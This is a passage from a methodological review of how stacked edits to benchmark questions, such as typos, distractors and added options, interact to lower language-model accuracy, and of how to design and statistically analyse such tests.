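The opposite happens when one word can make up for the loss of another. In the question "How many hearts does an octopus, a sea animal with eight arms, have?", either the name or the description may be enough to identify the animal. Garbling one of them then does little harm, but garbling both removes the information the model needs to identify the animal.

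The table shows the two cases for a clue that adds 2 to the log-odds of the right answer. The numbers are invented.

| How the clue works | Loss from first edit | Loss from second edit | Sum | Loss from both | Interaction in log-odds |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| The model needs both parts | 2 | 2 | 4 | 2 | −2 |
| Either part is enough | 0 | 0 | 0 | 2 | +2 |

The simulated medical consultations probably contain examples of both. Withholding information overlapped with dominating the conversation, but in the inner-ear case it removed the facts that would have corrected the invented symptoms.

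There is less evidence from edited benchmark questions. Meaningful names in a program could serve as a backup when junk code is added, but the code experiments found only a small interaction. Testing for a backup would require identifying a clue that can replace another, then removing each separately and both together.

### Broken tokens

Language models process text as tokens, which are whole words or pieces of words. A common word is often a single token, but a misspelling can split it into several pieces that rarely appeared together in training. A second typo in the same word may then do less harm than it would alone, because the first has already split the familiar token.

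*How Perturbations Propagate* followed six kinds of edit, including typos, random replacement words and synonyms, through small models from the GPT-2 and Qwen2.5 families. It applied each kind separately to Wikipedia passages. One measure was how much the model's continuation changed, from 0 (no change) to 1 (complete change). The table shows the results for GPT-2. Typo rates are percentages of characters, and the other rates are percentages of words.

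| Edit | 5% edited | 30% edited | 50% edited |
|---|---|---|---|
| Typos | 0.51 | 0.80 | 0.85 |
| Random replacement words | 0.21 | 0.57 | 0.66 |
| Synonyms | 0.13 | 0.42 | 0.54 |

Typos did much of their damage at the lowest rate, partly because a word has several characters that can go wrong. If 5 percent of characters are wrong, about 23 percent of five-letter words contain a typo. This rises to 83 percent of words when 30 percent of characters are wrong, and 97 percent when half are. Most typos added beyond the 30 percent rate therefore fall on words that are already misspelled, which could explain why the curve flattens.

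The overlap may extend to other edits that change tokens, such as adding spaces inside words or merging words. However, synonyms and random replacement words also had a diminishing effect, so broken tokens are not the only possible reason for a flattening curve. The measure cannot exceed 1, which would also flatten the curves.

The study also compared activations on clean and edited text. Typos and random characters changed them the most, but those edits also change the number of tokens, so the comparison matches up different parts of the text. It therefore can't show how much of the change comes from broken tokens.

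### Competition for attention

A model uses attention to set how much each earlier token contributes to what it computes next. These contributions are shares that add up to 100 percent, so more attention to one piece of text means less for the rest.

In an invented example, a clue has a weight of 9 and the rest of the question has a weight of 1, so the clue receives 90 percent of the attention. A distracting sentence adds a weight of 3, and a typo in the clue halves the clue's weight to 4.5.

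| Edits | Clue's share of attention | Drop in points | Sum of separate drops | Interaction |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 90.0 | | | |
| Typo | 81.8 | 8.2 | | |
| One distractor | 69.2 | 20.8 | | |
| Two distractors | 56.3 | 33.8 | 41.5 | −7.8 |
| Typo and distractor | 52.9 | 37.1 | 29.0 | +8.1 |

The effects of the two distractors overlap because the second competes for attention with the first as well as with the clue. The typo and one distractor together take away more attention than the sum of what each takes away alone. On the log-odds scale, though, their effects add exactly, because the typo divides the odds by 2, the distractor divides them by 4, and both together divide them by 8.

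This agrees with two results from the accuracy tests. Adding a second batch of plausible wrong options lowered accuracy only a little further, and accuracy on maths problems fell more slowly as irrelevant sentences accumulated. But neither experiment measured attention, and a real model has many attention heads, each distributing attention in its own way.

*How Perturbations Propagate* measured attention in GPT-2's 144 heads with 30 percent of the text edited. Some heads attend to the text that followed an earlier occurrence of the current text. The more strongly a head behaved this way, the more its attention tended to spread out after an edit. The correlation was positive for all six kinds of edit, ranging from 0.27 for random characters to 0.61 for shuffled words.

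The researchers also ran the model on edited text while restoring the output of one head to its value on clean text. Restoring heads that tend to copy the tokens they attend to usually repaired more of the damage. The correlation was 0.74 when the edit replaced tokens at random and 0.60 when it shuffled them. If different edits do much of their damage through the same heads, their effects could overlap. But the copying heads may have more influence on the output in general, and the researchers did not combine different kinds of edit.

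### Does reasoning before answering help?

A model that reasons before it answers can restate a garbled question clearly or identify irrelevant details. It can also misinterpret the question at the start and carry the mistake through every later step.

Romanou and colleagues compared Claude Opus 4.5 with and without written reasoning on six benchmarks. They added typos, removed function words or inserted extra spaces, making one kind of edit at a time.

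| | Clean accuracy | Accuracy after edits | Drop | Clean errors | Errors after edits | Increase in errors |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Without reasoning | 92.00 | 89.21 | 2.79 | 8.00 | 10.79 | 35% |
| With reasoning | 93.02 | 90.64 | 2.38 | 6.98 | 9.36 | 34% |

Reasoning reduced the drop in accuracy by 0.41 points, or about 15 percent. But it also raised accuracy on clean questions, and the edits increased the number of errors by about a third both with and without reasoning. Almost all of the smaller drop therefore comes from the higher starting accuracy, and reasoning hardly changed the model's sensitivity to the edits.

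One reason may be that edits also damage the model's reasoning. Romanou and colleagues had GPT-5 grade the reasoning from 0 to 100 without regard to whether the final answer was right. Editing the questions lowered the grade by about 2 points, and better-graded reasoning more often led to a right answer. However, GPT-5 had the correct answer while grading, which may have influenced its grades.

Wang, Zhang and colleagues (2025), in *Bounds of Chain-of-Thought Robustness*, looked for a mathematical limit on how much an edit can change the result of reasoning. They treat reasoning as a series of steps, each of which uses the result of the previous step and the edited question. After K steps, their limit is:

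change in result ≤ (A × γᴷ + C × (1 − γᴷ) / (1 − γ)) × size of the edit

Here A is the largest change after the first step, relative to the size of the edit. γ is the share of an earlier change that can pass to the next step, and C is how much new change can enter each time the model uses the edited question. γ is assumed to be below 1, so old errors fade. With many steps, the limit approaches C / (1 − γ) times the size of the edit.

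The formula doesn't support Wang and colleagues' conclusion that more steps reduce the effect of an edit but can never remove it. Its upper limit on the change falls with more steps only if A is larger than C / (1 − γ). In their model, the clean and edited versions start from the same blank state, so the first step can't introduce a change larger than C, and A can't exceed C. The limit therefore rises with more steps. If A and C are both 1 and γ is 0.5, the limit is 1.5 after one step and 1.75 after two, and it approaches 2. An upper limit above zero also doesn't prove that any damage remains, because the actual change can be smaller.

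Their experiments better support the claim that reasoning helps. They asked four models with 7 or 8 billion parameters the same questions under different prompts and measured how much the answers varied, from 0 for full agreement to 1 for the greatest disagreement. As the number of reasoning steps the prompts required rose from 1 to 16, disagreement fell at first and then levelled off.

The closest comparison is between Llama-3.1-8B and a version of it trained on DeepSeek-R1's reasoning. The reasoning version's answers varied less on all three benchmarks, with disagreement scores of 0.16 against 0.37 on competition mathematics, 0.29 against 0.35 on a harder version of MMLU, and 0.37 against 0.47 on graduate-level science. It was also more accurate on all three, which may explain some of the difference, because a model that gets more questions right usually varies less. A model can also give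 the same wrong answer every time, so low disagreement does not establish accuracy.

None of these experiments stacked different edits, so they can't explain why DeepSeek-R1 held up under the five-edit chain that most other models failed. Boix-Adsera and Tessler combined many small changes in prompts for reasoning models, although again only for questions without a right answer. They excluded cases where the model already gave nearly the same answer every time. GPT-5.6 Terra answered "yes" to the question about causing harm in 31 percent of trials with one set of typos in the story about the walk and 87 percent with another. Changing the animals in a list moved Claude Sonnet 5 from never saying it was conscious to always saying so.

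## Do heavily edited questions still have the same right answer?

Heavily edited questions often keep the same right answer, but few studies have checked them after the last edit. An edit can remove a fact the question needs or make a second option correct. The grader may then mark a model wrong even though no reader could do better. Such spoiled questions are the main rival explanation for large combined drops in accuracy, because each edit in a chain can spoil a few more.

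### How spoiled questions accumulate

Suppose each edit has a 98 percent chance of preserving a question's right answer, regardless of earlier edits. After five edits, 0.98⁵ = 90.4 percent of questions still have the same right answer. A model that scores 80 percent on unedited questions, and has no trouble with the edits themselves, will score 0.904 × 80 = 72.3 percent if the grader marks its responses to all the other questions wrong. The table shows the same calculation for other probabilities.

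| Questions that survive each edit | Survive all five | Single-edit drop | Sum of five drops | Combined drop | Interaction |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 99.8% | 99.0% | 0.2 | 0.8 | 0.8 | 0.0 |
| 98% | 90.4% | 1.6 | 8.0 | 7.7 | −0.3 |
| 94% | 73.4% | 4.8 | 24.0 | 21.3 | −2.7 |
| 90% | 59.0% | 8.0 | 40.0 | 32.8 | −7.2 |

Independent spoiling can therefore cause a large combined drop, but not one larger than the sum of the single-edit drops. Each single-edit test already includes the questions that its edit spoils, and the combined drop follows the proportional baseline. Spoiling can explain a superadditive loss only if some combinations of edits spoil questions that no single edit spoils.

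### Two harmless edits that spoil a question together

In this invented example, one edit shortens the question and the other adds a plausible wrong option. Octopuses and squid both have three hearts, but a squid has ten limbs.

| Version | Question | Options | Right answer |
|---|---|---|---|
| Original | Which animal with eight limbs has three hearts? | (A) spider (B) crab (C) octopus (D) starfish | C |
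| Shortened | Which animal has three hearts? | (A) spider (B) crab (C) octopus (D) starfish | C |
| Added option | Which animal with eight limbs has three hearts? | (A) spider (B) crab (C) octopus (D) starfish (E) squid | C |
| Both edits | Which animal has three hearts? | (A) spider (B) crab (C) octopus (D) starfish (E) squid | C and E |

Checking each edit alone would miss a question that has two right options only when both edits are applied. If this happened to 10 questions in 100, a model that otherwise answered every question correctly would lose about 5 points by choosing between the two right options at random. Neither edit alone would lower its accuracy, so the interaction would be +5 points even though the model has no weakness.

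The chain that DeepSeek-V3 wrote for AutoEvoEval contains both of these edits. It adds plausible wrong options in the second step and shortens the question in the fourth, which can delete the words that ruled out an added option. Wu and Liu write that every round included a check that the questions were still solvable and the answer key was correct, but they don't describe the check or report how many questions failed it.

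### What Brittlebench checked

Romanou and colleagues published their checks, which concentrated on the four edits most likely to damage a question: typos, deleted function words, merged words and split words. For each edit, they used GPT-5 to compare 100 original questions from each of six benchmarks with their edited versions, 2,400 pairs in all, and judge whether the edit had removed or changed anything needed for the answer. Five edited questions failed, for a reported survival rate of 99.8 percent. In some failures, the edit broke a phrase such as "greater than" or deleted an "of" or "to" that related two quantities.

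Three experts also labelled 35 pairs for each edit and benchmark. Romanou and colleagues report that the experts agreed with GPT-5 94 percent of the time, but not how many questions the experts considered spoiled, which may be many more than GPT-5 did. If GPT-5 flagged as few questions in this sample as it did overall, it passed nearly all of them, so most of the 6 percent disagreement must be questions that the experts rejected. The experts also agreed with each other only 89 percent of the time, which would be hard to explain if almost every question were clearly intact. However, the sample may have included deliberately spoiled questions, as the team's separate check of paraphrases did, and this could explain the disagreements even if the edits themselves spoiled few questions.

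If each edit keeps the right answer 99.8 percent of the time, five edits in a row would spoil 1 percent of questions, but at 94 percent they would spoil 27 percent.

For pairs of edits, Romanou and colleagues mention checking only that the second edit did not overwrite the first. They describe no check that the question could still be answered after both edits, so the 99.8 percent figure applies only to single edits. But if the two edits spoil questions independently, spoiled questions could explain only a small part of the worst pair's drop of about 45 percent. Even two edits that each left 94 percent of questions answerable would together spoil only 12 percent.

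The result also depends on what the judge has to decide. Tran asked Llama-3.3-70B whether an edited text had the same meaning as the original, and it accepted only 74 percent of word-level edits. This standard is stricter than Brittlebench's, because a question can change slightly in meaning and keep its right answer. Tran tested only six original texts, however, and the judge was sometimes lenient, accepting a rewrite of "What is the capital of France" that begins "Why did the capital of France".

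### What people find in altered texts

Most evidence from human judgments comes from adversarial text, which a program has altered until a classifier mislabels it. Early studies often asked people only how similar the altered text was to the original. *Reevaluating Adversarial Examples in Natural Language* (2020) proposed asking them instead to rate from 1 to 5 whether the meaning was preserved, and accepting an edit only if its average score reached a set threshold.

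In several later studies, people judged that most altered texts had not kept their original meaning. In *OpenFact at CheckThat! 2024* (2024), they judged that only 11 percent kept their meaning, although an automatic similarity measure had rated the texts much higher. That measure compares texts sentence by sentence and averages the scores, so reversing the meaning of one sentence hardly changes the score of a long text. In *Robustness of Misinformation Classification Systems to Adversarial Examples Through BeamAttack* (2025), people judged that 7 percent of altered texts kept their meaning, 63 percent had changed it and 30 percent were nonsense. The program had replaced words with others that fit the context, sometimes their opposites.

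In *From Adversarial Arms Race to Model-centric Evaluation*, Chen, Gao and colleagues (2023) tested whether texts keep the same right answer as edits accumulate. Three annotators compared each altered text with its original and voted on whether it kept the same label and the meaning that determined the label. The table shows the percentage of texts that passed. Its column headings give the share of characters changed for heavy typos and sound-alike spellings, and the share of words changed for light typos (one per affected word) and synonyms.

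| Edit | 5% | 10% | 30% | 50% | 80% |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Heavy typos | 96 | 94 | 26 | 6 | 2 |
| Light typos | 100 | 100 | 100 | 82 | 64 |
| Sound-alike spellings | 100 | 100 | 100 | 100 | 98 |
| Synonyms | 44 | 32 | 20 | 14 | 14 |

The damage that heavy typos do to the texts themselves also compounds. If changing each 10 percent of characters independently left 94 percent of texts intact, 83 percent would still be intact with 30 percent of characters changed, but only 26 percent were. A reader can probably work out a word with one wrong letter as long as the rest of the sentence is readable. A model tested on such heavily edited texts could show a sudden fall in accuracy that human readers would share.

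These figures are too pessimistic for ordinary benchmark edits. Each is based on 50 texts that had all fooled a classifier, and a text is more likely to fool a classifier if its meaning has changed. Random edits aren't filtered this way.

In *How do humans perceive adversarial text?* (2023), 378 participants assessed more than 3,000 texts, some of them altered by nine kinds of attack. They recognised 60 percent of the altered texts as changed by a computer, but a noticeable edit can still leave the meaning and the right answer intact.

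### Does meaning drift with every rewrite?

When a language model rewrites a text repeatedly, some properties keep drifting and others settle. In *Unveiling Attractor Cycles in Large Language Models* (2025), the similarity between a text and its paraphrases fell at the first rewrite, then stayed nearly constant for most models. The texts also tended to alternate slightly between two versions, so a fifth paraphrase may add little to the change made by the first.

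*LLM as a Broken Telephone* (2025) found more lasting damage in 30 news documents that models rephrased about 100 times. Similarity to the original fell quickly, while factual accuracy declined more steadily and had not clearly levelled off by the hundredth version. The loss was greatest when three different models took turns. Taking turns may be more like a chain of different edits than having one model rephrase repeatedly, because each new model can change what the last one left alone.

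A text can stay similar overall and still lose a word that matters. Belem, Wu and colleagues (2026), in *From 'May' to 'Is'*, measured how often paraphrasing made a statement sound more certain. Claude Haiku 4.5 made sentences from X-ray reports sound more certain in 20 percent of cases after one rewrite and 40 percent after five. For scientific findings, most of the change came with the first rewrite. Such a change can alter a question's right answer, since asking what a shadow on an X-ray may indicate is different from asking what it proves.

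Belem and colleagues describe the medical result as compounding, but it is subadditive in the sense used here. If each rewrite independently strengthened a fifth of the sentences not yet affected, 67 percent would sound more certain after five rewrites. The actual figure was 40 percent, probably because the same sentences are vulnerable each time or because later rewrites reverse some of the changes. Telling the models to preserve meaning and certainty and to add nothing unsupported reduced distortion in paraphrased scientific findings only from 51 to 40 percent, counting changes in both directions. Edits written by a model therefore still need to be checked, even when the model has been given such instructions.

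Losses also accumulate when models do more than paraphrase. *LLMs Corrupt Your Documents When You Delegate* (Laban, Schnabel and Neville, 2026) tested 19 models on long series of editing tasks in 52 professional fields. Gemini 3.1 Pro, Claude Opus 4.6 and GPT-5.4 corrupted an average of 25 percent of a document's content over 20 interactions. A constant loss of 1.4 percent per interaction would produce that total, but the paper found that the errors were few and severe.

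### Is the question spoiled or the model fooled?

The most direct test is to have people answer the final version of the question. They should not see the original, because a reader who has just seen "with eight limbs" may not notice that it is missing. The annotators in Brittlebench and in Chen and colleagues' study saw both versions. Human accuracy on the edited questions should also be compared with human accuracy on the clean ones, since few people can answer professional medicine questions in any form. Even then, a fall in human accuracy doesn't prove that a question is spoiled, because people can be confused by a question that is still answerable.

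Checking whether a strong model still answers correctly is an easier way to judge whether the edits spoiled the questions. DeepSeek-R1 scored 78.5 percent after AutoEvoEval's rule-based chain of edits. If it knew the answer to every intact question and guessed right on a quarter of the spoiled ones, the edits could have spoiled at most 29 percent of the questions. Five models fell by 68 points or more, and explaining their losses would require more than twice that share, so most of their loss must have another cause.

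The chain of edits written by DeepSeek-V3 seems more likely to have changed some right answers, because the accuracy losses vary much less between models. Among the seven models with a normal clean score, losses ranged from 6.8 to 71.3 points after the rule-based chain. The table shows their losses after the DeepSeek-V3 chain.

| Model | Drop in accuracy |
|---|---|
| DeepSeek-R1 | 27.8 |
| DeepSeek-V3 | 27.8 |
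| GPT-4 | 28.7 |
| GPT-3.5 | 28.7 |
| GLM-4 | 29.1 |
| Mistral-small | 37.6 |
| Gemini 1.5 | 43.0 |

Every model in the table lost at least 27.8 points, and five models lost almost the same amount. Spoiled questions, whose original answer is no longer right, would produce this pattern because they lower a strong model's accuracy about as much as a weaker one's. They would explain DeepSeek-R1's whole loss if each of the five edits spoiled about 8 percent of the questions. Edits that keep the original answer right but mislead every model would produce the same pattern, so only having people answer the edited questions could show which explanation is correct. Results elsewhere in AutoEvoEval also suggest that GPT-4, GPT-3.5 and GLM-4 may be a single model.

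A strong model's success can also mislead, because the model may have memorized a well-known benchmark question in training and so can fill in the missing words. Its failure is even harder to interpret. *LBA* (2026) used GPT-4o to check movie reviews altered by five attack methods. GPT-4o classified 91.5 percent of the original reviews correctly, but its consistency rate on the altered ones was only 61 to 66 percent. Either the attacks changed the meaning of many reviews, or they caused GPT-4o to misclassify them too.

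Scores below chance, like those after the rule-based chain, rule out pure guessing but don't identify the cause. Two possible causes are that the model is attracted to a wrong option, or that the edits have made another option right and the answer key is now wrong.

Undoing each edit separately can help show which edits cause the damage. Restoring "with eight limbs" would repair the squid question, and so would removing the squid. If accuracy recovers in both cases, the damage requires both edits, but the edited question may still have the same right answer, because accuracy would also recover if the combination had merely confused the model. A stricter test is to have someone reconstruct the original from the edited text alone. Nobody could recover "with eight limbs" from the shortened question, so the edit removed information. However, that information may be irrelevant to the answer, as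 it was before the squid was added.

### Real questions can be ambiguous too

One objection is that users also send garbled and incomplete questions, so removing every spoiled question would make a test unrealistically clean. Chen and colleagues defend obvious typos because real users make them, but still require the altered text to keep its meaning.

The objection is fair if the aim is to predict how often a system will give users the answer they wanted. A test with that aim should include questions that have lost a necessary detail, provided they are as common in the test as in real use. Applying a chain of five edits chosen by researchers doesn't guarantee that match. A multiple-choice test also forces the model to pick an option even when the best response would be to ask which animal the user meant, a question real users could answer.

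Without a check of the final questions, a test can therefore show only that accuracy falls on the edited text. Showing that the model is fragile requires counting failures only on questions that people can still answer from the edited version alone. The same restriction applies to measuring the interaction, so all four accuracies should come from the questions that people can still answer after both edits. Otherwise, failures on questions like the one about the squid will be mistaken for a weakness in the model.

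## How should stacked edits be tested?

To test whether two edits together lower accuracy by more than the sum of their separate drops, researchers should give a model the same questions unedited, with each edit alone, and with both edits. They should also publish the result for every question, because readers can't calculate the uncertainty in the interaction between the edits from the four overall accuracies alone.

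### Building the test

Suppose edit A adds typos and edit B removes punctuation. A test of the pair could go like this:

1. Check a sample of real messages to see whether the two flaws occur together.
2. Make four versions of each question: clean, A only, B only, and A then B. Add B then A if the order can change the text.
3. Keep only the questions that people can still answer after both edits.
4. Run the model several times on every version.
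5. Calculate the interaction with a 95 percent interval, and compare the result with more than one baseline.

Edits that are realistic on their own may not be realistic together. Tran's software library narrows the choice by marking the edits that a real user could produce. But phone keyboard typos and letters misread by a scanner come from different sources and will seldom appear in the same message. If a company already knows the full prompt its system sends, Jadhav and colleagues recommend testing that exact prompt.

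When a test combines typos with another edit, it should use the same typos as the test with typos alone. Otherwise a model might fail only because the second set of typos happened to be worse. Wan and Wang (2026) followed this rule in *M3-Test*, which tested four models that answer questions about pictures. Each combined test reused the exact image and question from the two single-edit tests.

The number of tests grows quickly if every order is included. In an example from *TestifAI* (Arif, Botoeva and colleagues, 2026), three edits at six levels of severity each, including "no edit", make 216 combinations, or 916 if the order matters.

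### How many questions does it take?

Suppose accuracy is near 80 percent in all four conditions and each condition uses different questions. A single result, scored 1 for right and 0 for wrong, has a variance of 0.8 × 0.2 = 0.16. The interaction equals A + B − clean − both, and the variances of four independent accuracies add up. With n questions per condition, the standard error, which is the typical size of the error due to chance, is:

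√(4 × 0.16 / n) = 0.8 / √n

With 237 questions, the number in AutoEvoEval's World History set, the standard error is 5.2 points. A 95 percent interval extends 1.96 times as far, or about 10 points in each direction. Narrowing it to 2 points in each direction requires (1.96 × 0.8 / 0.02)², or about 6,150 questions. A single-edit drop involves only two accuracies, so measuring it with the same precision requires half as many questions.

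Longer chains need far more questions. The sum of five single-edit drops includes the clean accuracy five times and the combined drop includes it once, so any error in the clean accuracy is multiplied by four in the interaction. For a chain of k edits, the 4 in the formula becomes k² − k + 2, which is 22 for five edits. With 237 questions, the standard error is then about 12 points. Wu and Liu reused the same questions, so their standard error is probably smaller. After the rule-based chain, six of their models lost 10 to 27 points more than the sum of the single-edit drops, but the excess for any one of those models is less certain than its size suggests.

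Reusing the same questions usually helps because a hard question tends to be hard in every version, so its difficulty cancels out when the scores are subtracted. If the results in every pair of conditions have the same correlation ρ, the variance is 1 − ρ times what it would be with different questions in each condition. Miller (2024), in *Adding Error Bars to Evals*, recommends the same approach for comparing two models. Miller writes in an example that a correlation of 0.5 cuts the variance by a third, but the paper's formula gives a half.

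| Correlation between conditions | Questions needed for ±2 points |
|---|---|
| 0 (different questions) | 6,150 |
| 0.5 | 3,070 |
| 0.8 | 1,230 |

Wang (2025) found in *Measuring all the noises of LLM Evals* that comparisons between two models on the same questions usually behave as if the correlation were about 0.5. One model answering two versions of a question probably agrees with itself more often than two models agree with each other, so 3,070 may be a cautious estimate.

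### From single questions to an interval

The interaction can also be calculated for each question as A + B − clean − both, where a right answer scores 1 and a wrong one 0. The table shows this for 1,000 invented questions, with the same accuracies as the earlier superadditive example: 80 percent clean, 72 with edit A, 70 with edit B and 55 with both.

| Clean | A only | B only | Both | Questions | Contribution of each |
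|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| right | right | right | right | 530 | 0 |
| right | right | right | wrong | 110 | +1 |
| right | right | wrong | wrong | 60 | 0 |
| right | wrong | right | wrong | 40 | 0 |
| right | wrong | wrong | wrong | 60 | −1 |
| wrong | right | right | right | 20 | +1 |
| wrong | wrong | wrong | wrong | 180 | 0 |

The contributions add up to 110 − 60 + 20 = 70 across 1,000 questions, so the interaction is +7 points. Only 190 of the questions contribute anything, which makes the standard error 1.4 points. Calculating it from the four accuracies alone, and treating them as independent, would give 2.9 points.

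A bootstrap gives an interval without a special formula for each baseline:

1. Draw 1,000 questions at random from the 1,000, allowing repeats, so that some appear several times and others not at all.
2. Keep all four results of each drawn question together.
3. Recalculate the four accuracies and the interaction.
4. Do this 2,000 times and report the range that holds the middle 95 percent of the results.

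Miller considers the bootstrap unnecessary for a plain average, where the standard error is enough. It is more useful for the proportional and log-odds baselines, which multiply and divide accuracies. For the invented questions, the intervals are approximately:

| Baseline | Predicted accuracy | Observed accuracy | Shortfall | 95 percent interval |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Sum of drops | 62 | 55 | 7 | 4.3 to 9.7 |
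| Proportional | 63 | 55 | 8 | 5.6 to 10.4 |
| Log-odds | 60 | 55 | 5 | 1.8 to 8.2 |

All three intervals exclude zero, so the conclusion doesn't depend on the choice of baseline. With 237 questions and the same proportions, only the log-odds interval would include zero.

If some questions are related, the bootstrap has to draw whole groups of them. Wan and Wang's 1,500 questions came from only 1,065 images, so they drew images and took every question about each one. *A Calibrated Instrument for Detecting Disposition Drift in Language Models* (2026) resamples whole questions because paraphrases of one question are not independent. On MGSM, which contains the same maths problems in many languages, Miller found that the correct standard error was almost twice the one that ignores these groups.

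### Repeating the runs

A model that answers with some randomness can get the same question right in one run and wrong in the next. Wang calls this prediction noise and distinguishes it from data noise, which comes from the choice of questions. When two models answer the same questions, prediction noise is usually larger than data noise, and averaging several runs reduces it.

Wang's example is HumanEval, which has 164 programming problems. At 50 percent accuracy, two models have to differ by 11 points before the difference is statistically significant. Comparing them problem by problem lowers this to 8 points, and averaging over many answers to each problem as well lowers it to between 2 and 4.

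The first few repeat runs of each question help most. In Miller's example, the model's chance of answering correctly is spread evenly from 0 to 100% across the questions. Compared with one run per question, two runs cut the variance of the average score by a third, four by half and six by five ninths, and no number of runs can cut it by more than two thirds. Miller advises against lowering the temperature, the setting that controls how random the answers are, because this changes the model's behaviour and can make the results differ more from question to question.

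Each repeat should also use new random edits, because repeated answers to one set of typos don't show how other typos affect accuracy. For long chains of edits, the clean questions should get the most repeats, because their score is counted several times in the interaction. Researchers can check the whole procedure with a null test, which takes little compute. They split the runs on clean questions into four groups, treat them as the four conditions, and confirm that the interaction is close to zero.

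### Covering many edits cheaply

Five edits, each present or absent, make 2⁵ = 32 combinations, not counting different orders. A full factorial design, like the one Jadhav and colleagues used, tests all of them, while a fractional factorial design tests a balanced selection.

Sengupta (2026), in *Do Frontier Model Ingredients Add Up?*, used such a design to study five changes to how small language models are built and trained. Sengupta tested the 16 combinations with an odd number of changes: five with one, ten with three, and one with all five. Each result helps to estimate every effect, so the 16 combinations provide more information than they would if used for separate comparisons.

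Sengupta's design makes some effects impossible to tell apart, which statisticians call aliasing. If the five edits are typos, rewording, shuffled options, added options and extra details, the design can't separate an interaction between typos and rewording from a three-way interaction among the other three. Repeating the runs doesn't help, because it only measures the same mixture more precisely. The design works well if three-way interactions are small, and testing extra combinations can resolve the doubtful cases.

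This selection also leaves out the clean questions and every pair of edits. A simpler set, also of 16 conditions, consists of the clean questions, the five single edits and the ten pairs. It allows each pair's interaction to be estimated directly, without aliasing. But each estimate uses only four conditions, so its standard error is about twice as large as in the fractional design if noise is equal and independent across conditions.

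Software testers use another kind of selection, the covering array, when they want to find failures instead of measuring averages. A pairwise covering array includes every combination of settings for any two factors at least once. For three edits, four tests are enough:

| Test | Edit A | Edit B | Edit C |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | no | no | no |
| 2 | no | yes | yes |
| 3 | yes | no | yes |
| 4 | yes | yes | no |

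Any two columns contain all four combinations of yes and no. Programs such as ACTS and PICT, both listed in *An Extensive Empirical Study on Evaluation Metrics for Combinatorial Interaction Testing* (2026), build larger arrays.

The main argument for covering arrays comes from the US National Institute of Standards and Technology (NIST), which studied what triggers failures in ordinary software. According to NIST's *Combinatorial Methods for Trust and Assurance*, one or two factors cause most failures, and progressively fewer failures need three or more. A two-factor failure might occur, for example, only if the altitude is 0 and the volume is below 2.2. NIST's *Our Research Program* reports that no failure needed more than six factors across thousands of failure reports.

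Language models only partly fit this pattern, because a given pair of edits may make a model fail on one question and not on the next. Every row of the array therefore has to be run on many questions. Wan and Wang compared several ways to choose 25 combinations of edits to test on each question, using two Qwen models. Pairwise covering arrays found 53 to 57 percent of the questions that failed under some combination, and testing the strongest edits first found 65 to 68 percent. Ordering the tests based on which combinations had harmed other models found the most, about 80 percent.

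Testers can also save runs by predicting accuracy under larger combinations. Arif and colleagues tested all single edits and pairs, then trained a statistical model called a random forest on the results to predict accuracy under three or four edits. Across four image tasks and one text task, the error for groups of combinations averaged less than 7 percent, with 60 to 80 percent fewer runs. In the text task, an older language model, RoBERTa, judged whether two questions meant the same thing after edits such as typos and synonyms.

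A random forest predicts by averaging results from its training data, so it can't predict an accuracy below the lowest one there. It would therefore miss a collapse in accuracy that occurs only when three edits are combined. Arif and colleagues suggest adding some three-edit tests where such a collapse seems likely.

They also propose checking whether two edits act independently by multiplying the accuracies after each edit. This is correct only for a model with perfect clean accuracy. RoBERTa's was 91.2 percent, so if two edits left it at 90 and 80 percent, the proportional baseline would be 0.9 × 0.8 / 0.912 = 78.9 percent, not 72. An observed accuracy of 75 percent would be below the correct baseline but above the proposed one, so the combined damage would wrongly appear milder than that of independent edits.

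### When a combined test finds fewer faults

Software testers have also studied stacked edits, but they describe them in terms of metamorphic relations. A metamorphic relation is a rule for how an answer should change when the input changes, such as "paraphrasing the input should not change the answer". Testers don't need an answer key to check such a rule, because they only compare two answers. *From Untestable to Testable* (2026) applied 36 of these rules to GPT-4, LLaMA 3 and Hermes 2 in about 560,000 tests. On average, the models broke a rule in 18 percent of tests, although some were false alarms where the edit had changed the meaning.

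Composing two relations means applying one after the other and checking only the final answer. This saves runs because, as *Testing CPS with Design Assumptions-Based Metamorphic Relations and Genetic Programming* (2024) points out, one extra run is enough however many relations the tester combines.

But a composed test can miss faults that its parts would find. Suppose a model ignores negation and judges these statements:

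| Statement | Right answer | Model's answer |
|---|---|---|
| An octopus has three hearts. | true | true |
| It is false that an octopus has three hearts. | false | true |
| An octopus does not have three hearts. | false | true |
| It is false that an octopus does not have three hearts. | true | true |

A model can fail after either edit alone but pass after both, because the two errors cancel. *On the Cost-Effectiveness of Composite Metamorphic Relations for Testing Deep Learning Systems* (Arrieta, 2022) found in preliminary experiments on an image classifier that composed relations revealed fewer failures than their components.

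Stacked tests are still useful because ordinary single-edit tests can miss failures that need both edits. If a composed test fails, the model must have broken a rule either between the clean text and the text with edit A, or between that text and the text with both edits. Testing both steps would therefore catch every failure that the composed test catches. But the second step applies edit B to text that already contains edit A, while ordinary single-edit tests apply B to clean text.

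### What averages hide

Average accuracy can stay the same even when many answers change. Zhang, Koyejo and Yang (2026), in *The Illusion of Robustness*, placed about 10,000 tokens of meaningless letter strings before questions from four benchmarks. They ran each question 20 times without this text and 20 times with it, using ten different texts. The table shows some results on MMLU-Pro, a harder version of MMLU, in percentage points.

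| Model | Clean accuracy | Change in accuracy | Average change per question, in either direction | Average drop on the worst-hit tenth |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.5 | 80.2 | +0.3 | 2.4 | 10.0 |
| GPT-5.4 | 81.2 | −2.1 | 4.6 | 26.2 |
| DeepSeek-V4-Pro | 79.0 | +0.2 | 4.8 | 15.9 |
| Mistral-Large-3 | 74.9 | −3.6 | 8.3 | 47.3 |

DeepSeek-V4-Pro's accuracy barely moved because gains on some questions added about 2.5 points overall, while losses on others removed about 2.3. Even if the added text had no effect, one set of 20 runs would differ somewhat from another, and picking the worst-hit tenth would exaggerate the difference. Zhang and colleagues estimated the size of this chance effect by resampling only the clean runs, and subtracted it from the values in the last two columns.

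Different models changed their answers on different questions. On MMLU-Pro, the average correlation between two models' changes was zero, so a list of fragile questions made with one model is of little use for another. The affected questions also varied with the amount of text. For GPT-5.4, the questions affected by 10 tokens were almost unrelated to those affected by 10,000 (a correlation of 0.08). Testing a small edit may therefore not show which questions a larger version of it will affect.

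Wan and Wang's results show the same problem for combined edits. They applied 20 image edits and 20 text edits to each question, first separately and then in all 400 combinations. Readers can use their published averages to compare the drop from combined edits with the sum of the single-edit drops.

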